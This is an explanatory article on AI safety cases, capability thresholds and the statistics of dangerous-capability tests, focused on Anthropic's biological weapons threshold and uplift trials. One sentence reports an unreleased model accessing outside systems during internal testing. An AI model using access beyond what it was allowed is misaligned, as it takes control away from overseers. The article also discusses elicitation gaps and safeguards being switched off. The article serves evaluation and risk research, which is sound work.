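# Carrying Uncertainty Through AI Safety Cases Instead of Passing Point Thresholds

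## Safety cases, capability thresholds and the uncertainty in a test score

Before releasing a new model, companies that build the most capable AI models test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or giving useful help with a biological weapon. The developer usually sets a threshold beforehand. A score below the threshold counts as a reason to think the model is safe enough to release, and a score above it commits the developer to stronger safeguards or to stopping.

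However, the test score is uncertain, and so is everything that connects it with harm outside the laboratory. Engineers in some other dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, explicitly include this uncertainty in their risk calculations. They assign probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain quantity, then calculate a range of possible risks. People disagree about whether AI developers can or should do the same, and their debate uses terms from safety engineering, statistics and company policy.

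### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases entered formal use in Britain in 1965, for the nuclear industry. The stated setting matters because a model may be acceptably safe behind its developer's own interface, where filters screen inputs and outputs, but unsafe once anyone can download it.

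Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual anatomy. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Large claims break down into sub-claims. In miniature, a case might run like this:

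Claim: Releasing this model will not noticeably help attackers break into company networks.

Sub-claims: The model cannot perform the hard steps of such an attack, and the test covers those steps.

Evidence: The model solved 49 of 80 test tasks, fewer than the 56 at which the developer drew its line.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Nobody can test the top claim directly without real attackers and real victims, so the developer has replaced it with a related claim that a laboratory can test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this substitution and warns that it introduces approximation into the argument. The paper also raises the concern that a document written to prove safety can leave plausible failures unexamined. It recommends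 that developers model the risk in its own right and use the result as evidence in the safety case.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two such levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind (2025) runs "early-warning" evaluations and applies safeguards before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. These policies change quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and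 began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing.

Capability thresholds are usually defined in words. OpenAI's High level, for example, means capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". To apply this definition to test scores, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, which are levels of performance, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave OpenAI's zero per cent on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The policy describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it attaches no probability to any particular risk. Tests also don't always show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold,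 as Anthropic found with its threshold for biological weapons.

A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Confusingly, OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

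Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what society cares about. But they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them, because a company can measure a model's abilities far more reliably than it can estimate the resulting risk. They expect risk thresholds to play a larger part if risk estimates improve.

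### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model has solved 49 of 80 tasks, or 61 per cent, and the threshold is 70 per cent. How much does that score establish about the model's capability?

The uncertainty in a score depends partly on the number of tasks. If the model tries each task once and either succeeds or fails, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95 per cent interval, a range built to capture the true rate 95 times in 100, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Here that is 10.7 points, so the interval runs from about 51 to 72 per cent and includes the line. The line is invented, but the score is real. *CodeHOI* (2026), a harmless benchmark in which models write code to simulate hands handling objects, reports 61.3 per cent on 80 tasks, give or take 10.7 points, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. On sets of 20 tasks, its intervals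 widen to between 13 and 22 points either way. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Only generalized accuracy is of much use in a safety case, because attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's 80 tasks. Readers therefore need to know what a published interval covers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming ability, reports one interval for how much the score would change with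 a different but equally reasonable set of tasks, and another for how much it changes when the same model repeats the same tasks.

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. If the designers left out a decisive step of a real attack, adding a thousand similar tasks will not show whether the model can perform that step. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), adding tasks also helps little when most of the uncertainty comes from differences between scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. The extra tasks make the score for the existing set-up more precise but hardly make the broader claim about the model more reliable.

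The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in testing and what better prompting, tools or training could draw out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about capability that omits the method of elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The gap can be very large. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) models could use on each task. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability from roughly two hours of skilled human work to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

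Extra computing did not help everywhere. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. But where a score is still climbing when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, deliberately used simple methods that anyone could reproduce, so a determined specialist might have got higher scores. Sampling error can make a score too high or too low, but the elicitation gap mostly makes it too low, which puts the model's real ability closer to the threshold than the measured score. The "plus or minus 10.7 points" does not include this gap.

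Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation, not its result. The calculation needs an estimate of uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system. An expert attacker may gain little from a model that does well on the test, while a novice may gain a great deal or still fail at a step the model cannot help with. Koessler and colleagues add the number of malicious people, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. An assessment that ignores these people and defences can overestimate or underestimate the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, concludes that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or how damaging its use would be.

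Last, there are the safeguards. Mitigation efficacy is the share of risk that they remove, and together with uplift it gives a very simple model of the risk:

*R* = *N* × *u* × (1 − *m*)

*N* is the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, *u* is the average uplift without safeguards, *m* is mitigation efficacy, and *R* is the expected number of extra successful attacks per year. Safeguards that remove 99 per cent of the risk leave a tenth as much behind as safeguards that remove 90 per cent. If a developer cannot tell which of the two it has, its estimate of *R* is uncertain by a factor of ten, even before accounting for uncertainty in the test score.

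Regulators know about most of these problems. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and include a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people might circumvent or disable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no method for calculating its size.

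### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that this chain mixes. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that would remain even if every parameter were known. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Even an evaluator who knew that the model's success rate on the task was exactly 60 per cent could not predict with certainty whether the next run would succeed. The amount of this variation differs between tests. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent, but the models answered individual questions much more consistently in one set.

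Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it. For example, an evaluator may not know what a model would score with 20 times the token budget, but could find out by running the test. Touzet and colleagues regard most uncertainty about advanced AI as epistemic because there is little history to learn from, outside researchers have limited access, and even developers do not fully understand how their models work. The distinction matters in practice because further research before release can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not uncertainty due to chance.

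### Four ways to summarise a risk

Because its inputs are uncertain, *R* has a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values, some more probable than others. People usually want a shorter summary, and there are several. The median is the value that the true risk is equally likely to lie above or below. The mean is the average of all the values, weighted by their probabilities. The 95th percentile is the value that the true risk has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The exceedance probability, *P*(*R* > *L*), is the probability that the true risk lies above a stated limit *L*.

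Distributions of catastrophic risk are seldom symmetrical, because a small chance of having badly misjudged the danger gives them a long right tail. Their median and mean can therefore fall on opposite sides of a limit. Suppose the limit is one extra attack in 1,000 years. An analyst is 90 per cent confident that a model would cause one in 10,000 years, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it would cause one in 100. The median is a tenth of the limit, the mean is slightly above it, and the 95th percentile is ten times the limit. The probability of exceeding the limit is 10 per cent, and whether that passes depends on how high a probability the rule allows.

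So the same beliefs about the same model can justify releasing or withholding it, depending on which summary is used, and statistics alone cannot settle that choice. Someone who wants to limit the expected number of victims has reason to use the mean. A regulator who wants to be confident that the limit holds will prefer the 95th percentile, and keeping that below the limit means keeping the exceedance probability at or below 5 per cent. The median is the easiest of the four to satisfy, because it hardly changes when the worst cases get worse.

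Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that runs from level 0, where an analyst has only identified a hazard, to level 5. A single best estimate, such as a mean or median, is level 3. Level 4 is a curve showing the probability that damage will reach or exceed each amount. At level 5, the analyst draws a family of these curves. Their spread shows how much experts or data sources disagree, which separates epistemic uncertainty from chance.

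### Monte Carlo simulation

With three inputs of a convenient shape, a mathematician could work out the distribution of *R* on paper. Real risk models have many more, and the standard tool for them is Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with repetition:

1. Write down a formula that leads from the inputs to the risk, such as *R* = *N* × *u* × (1 − *m*).
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution in place of a single number, using test data where they exist and the judgement of specialists where they do not.
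3. Draw one value at random from each distribution and calculate *R*.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and keep every result.
5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, their average is the mean, 95 per cent of them lie at or below the 95th percentile, and the share above the limit is the exceedance probability.

The procedure is easy to run, but also easy to get wrong. It adds no knowledge, so if the distributions in the second step are invented, the one in the fifth is too. The inputs may also be correlated. People who are good at getting more out of a model are probably also good at getting round its safeguards, so high uplift and low mitigation efficacy will tend to occur together. Drawing each input separately in the third step misses this and makes the worst outcomes look rarer than they are. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues consider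 independence rarely justified, but report that most current AI risk models assume it.

The ordinary threshold test needs none of this. It only checks whether the score is below the threshold, and 49 is less than 56. Anyone can check the comparison, the developer set the threshold before seeing the score, and nobody has to agree on how many people will attempt an attack next year. What is lost when the number and choice of tasks, the elicitation gap, the path to real harm and the strength of the safeguards are all reduced to a single comparison?

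## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold and results that could not settle it

In May 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared a new model's result with its biological weapons threshold. The result was below the threshold, but so close that Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Nine months later, the company rewrote the policy that contained the threshold, partly because it could not tell for certain whether its models had crossed it.

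### If-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. It rested on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 added classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous material about weapons in what users type and what the model writes. It also added protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

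In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted the thresholds to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that competitors might adopt similar rules, and that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

The first version specified tests in advance and included a sixfold "scaling buffer" as a safety margin. This meant, roughly, that a model trained with six times the effective computing power should still fall short of the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers.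 Version 2.0, published that month, dropped both the prespecified tests and the buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that prespecified tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

From then on, Anthropic had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 14 May 2025, the company could release a model if it was far enough from the threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic therefore had to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was far from the threshold, even if it had no proof that the model had crossed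 it.

### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, its published report on their testing, Anthropic described how close the models came to this threshold.

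The most direct evidence was a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent (± 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent (± 11), and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent (± 13).

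Anthropic divided each assisted group's average by the control group's to get an uplift ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. According to its threat analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Both models were below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not be sure about Opus 4, which was too close.

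How precise was 2.53? For a ratio of two averages, the relative errors combine approximately as

*s* = √((*e*₁/*m*₁)² + (*e*₂/*m*₂)²)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two averages and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their standard errors. A 95 per cent interval runs from the ratio divided by exp(1.96*s*) to the ratio multiplied by it. The difficulty is that Anthropic did not define its "±" beside these results. If it is the standard deviation among about nine participants, the standard error of each average is 13/√9, or 4.3 points. Then *s* is 0.19, and the interval for Opus 4 runs from 1.8 to 3.6. But the "±" could also be a 95 per cent interval already, or a standard error, and both of those give wider results.

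| Meaning of "±" | Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) | Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

These figures are rough because the approximation is poor for groups this small. Still, every interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. The Sonnet 4 result is less reassuring, because only its narrowest interval stays below 2.8, and Anthropic noted that the trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of 13 points is about half of that group's score of 25 but only a fifth of the Opus 4 group's 63. Testing more people without the AI would therefore have done the most to make the ratio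 more precise.

No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25 per cent and even a perfect score in the assisted group would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two averages, it was also out of reach, since the difference could not exceed 0.75. The trial could therefore help to show that a model was safe enough, but could not show that one was dangerous.

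Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the threshold and a score above 80 per cent as evidence that a model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and short of Anthropic's cutoff of 27. Every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors. After questioning the models for three days, Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers.

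Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The trial was imprecise, but the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies that July, listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out, and Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for carrying one out. In 2026 it reported that it had also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals. The description fits the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to.

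Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks.

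Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

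After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated effect of AI on a typical task was 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The upper end of that interval is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but there are good reasons not to treat the trial as ruling out the danger that the company could not rule out in May 2025. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. More practised users might have gained more, which is another form of the elicitation gap. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models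 were also old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6.

### The zone of ambiguity

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the laboratory paper. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that pre-set capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. It gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Longer studies might have settled the matter, but stronger models were available by the time those studies finished.

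Other tests have had the same problem as Anthropic's quick tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge had rapidly saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum. A saturated test can't show that a new model is safely below a threshold, and it gives little idea of how far above one the model might be.

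Applying safeguards as a precaution also reduced the need to measure the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still used Opus 4's results of 63 per cent and a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4.6, because the company had not repeated the trial. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, and reserved expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This makes sense if the only question is which safeguards to apply, but it meant that nobody was using the trial to find out how much the risk had grown since Opus 4.

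Anthropic ran a different trial, on virology, for its later model Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the best-equipped group. The ratio is again about 2.5, but the trials differed too much for the match to mean anything. A perfect score would again have produced a ratio below 5.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For biological weapons that novices might build, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that each developer "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This amounts to asking for a safety case that covers the likelihood of harm as well as the model's ability, but the policy sets no number for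 either. Anthropic also began publishing regular Risk Reports, which rate the remaining risk in words.

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic blamed the change on a political climate hostile to regulation and on the need, at higher levels, for safeguards that no company could put in place alone. Better measurement would not have removed either obstacle.

### Later changes to the biological threshold

Since version 3.0, the policy has had two biological thresholds, which also cover chemical weapons. The novice threshold closely follows the 2025 wording but omits radiological and nuclear weapons and now requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It has stayed the same through version 3.4.

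The threshold for *novel* weapons has changed more. Its predecessor, added in March 2025, covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed this to significant help to threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, in making weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts, perhaps only hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon now need only be capable of consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19.

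Anthropic lowered the amount of damage required and made the required capability more specific. It said it did this to follow the threat more closely. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, revised the threshold for automated research but did not change either biological threshold.

The new wording is easier to picture than "significantly help", but it is hard to see how a test would show that a model can replace a world-leading specialist. The policy gives no score or probability that would count as meeting the threshold. Trained users are also a real concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons.

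### How well fixed thresholds held up

There is still a strong case for if-then thresholds. They are easy for outsiders to check, they require no estimate of the number of attackers, and if they are fixed before testing, a company will find it hard to move them quietly once a valuable model is ready for sale. A rule that requires safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out danger also already allows for uncertainty. A probability distribution is worth producing only if it could change a decision, and it could not have changed Anthropic's decision in May 2025, because the company would have applied ASL-3 whether the true uplift from Opus 4 was 1.8 or 3.6.

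That last argument is the best of them, and events inside the company mostly support it. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But the precaution had a large gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers were off for exchanges with contractors for 11 months. That was a failure to apply the safeguards everywhere, and reading the test scores differently would not have prevented it.

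The other advantages are weaker than they look. Anthropic kept the wording of its main threshold fairly steady, but the tests and safeguards attached to it changed. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024. Deloitte updated its rubric between one model and the next, so 2.8 may not have meant the same thing in both rounds. Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic had reasons for each change, and some of the tests probably improved. Still, the threshold's wording did not fix the procedure for deciding whether a model had crossed it.

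Outside checking is also limited because Anthropic withholds some biological test results and thresholds that it considers sensitive, though it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Even with the published figures, readers can't tell how much confidence to place in the difference between 2.53 and 2.8 without knowing what "±" means.

The threshold still depends on an estimate about attackers, though it doesn't show that estimate. The figures of 2.8 and 5 came from a threat analysis, and Anthropic wrote that its best estimates of how trial results translate into real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which risk estimates help to set capability thresholds. But anyone who accepts the 2.8 threshold also accepts the model behind it, which the system card doesn't provide.

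The gap between 2.8 and 5 can be read as a safety margin and compared with the error in the trial. Suppose a model had scored exactly 2.8, the highest ratio Anthropic considered acceptable. The upper end of its interval would have been about 4.0, 4.9 or 8.3, depending on which of the three meanings of "±" is right. With the first, the margin leaves some room for the elicitation gap and for the difference between a written plan and laboratory work. With the second, sampling error alone uses up nearly the whole margin, and with the third, the margin is far too small. In practice Anthropic was more cautious than its 2.8 threshold, since it accepted 1.70 but treated 2.53 as too close. The cutoff it actually used was somewhere between those two ratios, but it did not publish a figure.

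This uncertainty hardly mattered inside Anthropic, because the people making the decision could use their judgement and the safeguards were affordable. It mattered more when the company tried to persuade others. Anthropic says that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. Outsiders can learn very little about the risk from a precautionary decision, because Anthropic would apply the same safeguards to a model with a 5 per cent chance of being over the threshold as to one with a 95 per cent chance. A government deciding whether to impose costs on every developer would want to know which of those probabilities applied.

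A published probability might not have persuaded anyone. With so few participants, an honest distribution for Opus 4 would have been very wide, and a government that did not want to regulate could have pointed to its lower end. The stronger argument for attempting one is that precautions become more burdensome as models improve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A company that had to provide such security whenever it could not rule out the need might have to stop development altogether. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. When precautions are this disruptive, the company also has reason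 to care whether the chance that they are needed is 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

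## A threshold test recalculated as a probability distribution

To estimate how likely it is that a model has crossed a capability threshold, an analyst must decide which quantities are uncertain and by how much. In the example below, the test result, attackers and safeguards are invented. We first estimate the probability that the model is over the threshold, then the yearly risk of harm.

### Twelve tasks out of 40

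A developer decides that a success rate of 40 per cent would cross the threshold, then gives a model 40 tasks. The model solves 12, or 30 per cent, so it is below the threshold.

To turn this result into a probability, an analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed before the test, and updates it with the score to get a posterior. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. With that prior, the posterior is a Beta distribution, a curve over rates between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one, which here gives Beta(13, 29). About 11 per cent of the area under the curve is above 0.4, and this is the probability that the model's true success rate exceeds the threshold. The middle 95 per cent of the area covers success rates from 18 to 46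 per cent.

The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is subjective, and specialists disagree about how to respond. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses uniform priors so that the test result alone determines the error bars. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present a statistical framework from the UK's AISI in *HiBayES*, reply in effect that evaluators usually know something already, for example from an earlier model in the same family, and should state it openly. The choice makes a modest difference here. If the analyst had expected a rate of about 40 per cent, as confidently as if 20 earlier tasks had shown it, the probability of exceeding the threshold would rise from 11 to 14 per cent.

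The normal approximation, the standard-error formula behind most published error bars, is more common than either method. It gives only an 8 per cent chance of being over the threshold. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The method works well with thousands of questions, but dangerous-capability tests seldom have that many.

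An interval computed from the standard error fails completely when a model solves nothing, the result a developer most hopes for, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. With a uniform prior, a score of 0 out of 40 still leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 7 per cent, which might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Whether 11 per cent is acceptable depends on the rule. If the developer requires the probability of being over the line to be below 5 per cent, a model can solve at most 10 of the 40 tasks and pass, because 11 successes give a probability of 5.7 per cent. Under the original rule, a model could pass with 15 successes and a 39 per cent chance of being over the line. So a simple threshold can allow for sampling error if the developer does this calculation in advance and lowers the pass mark from 15 to 10. Outsiders could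 check the new mark as easily as the old one.

Elicitation changes the answer much more than the prior does. Suppose better prompting and tools would multiply the model's odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by 1.5. The measured odds of 12 to 28, or 0.43, would rise to 0.64, a success rate of 39 per cent. The model would then exceed the threshold if its success rate under the original test conditions was above 30.8 per cent, which has a posterior probability of 49 per cent. If better elicitation doubled the odds, the probability of exceeding the threshold would be 79 per cent. To keep that probability below 5 per cent with the factor of 1.5, the pass mark would have to be 7 tasks.

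### Statistical methods for small and uneven tests

The calculation also assumed that the 40 tasks were independent, but real tasks often come in groups. For example, a model that can't use a particular program will fail every task that needs it. If the 40 tasks came in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 18 independent tasks. The chance of being over the threshold would then be about 21 per cent instead of 11. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups produced reliable intervals at every sample size.

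Hierarchical Bayesian models are the general tool for this. They estimate a success rate for each group and an overall rate at the same time, and pull the estimates for groups with little data towards the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues recommend these models for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points. Such small evaluations are becoming common because a single attempt at some agentic tasks costs hundreds of dollars.

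Hierarchical models can also change the headline score. In one demonstration, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47 per cent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78 per cent, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate was halfway between the two subjects' scores. If a threshold applied to the overall score, the number of questions in each subject could decide whether the model crossed it.

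Under one of the framework's rules, two models count as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is risky in a safety case because, with little data, an interval may be so wide that it contains almost any other interval. A developer shouldn't use the rule to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

Later work mostly supports the hierarchical approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that those that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the best-known alternative, which resamples whole groups of tasks. NIST reached a similar conclusion when it applied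 related statistical models to results from 22 language models. Its intervals were narrower than those from simple averages but relied on more assumptions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between repeated runs of a task from the differences between tasks, so an evaluator can see whether adding runs or adding tasks would narrow the interval more.

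Money spent on repeating test items is often better spent elsewhere. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI program that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 attempts each, the program would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping early is dangerous when successes are rare, so the program makes its interval five times as wide when a model's measured success rate is below 1 per cent. None of the nine evaluations had a rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

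Google DeepMind researchers proposed two other ways to measure rare successes with fewer runs. One splits a task into milestones and estimates the chance of passing each. The other uses human experts' guidance to help estimate how often a model would succeed by itself. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that both methods made estimates less variable but tended to make them too low, which is worse for a safety case than imprecision.

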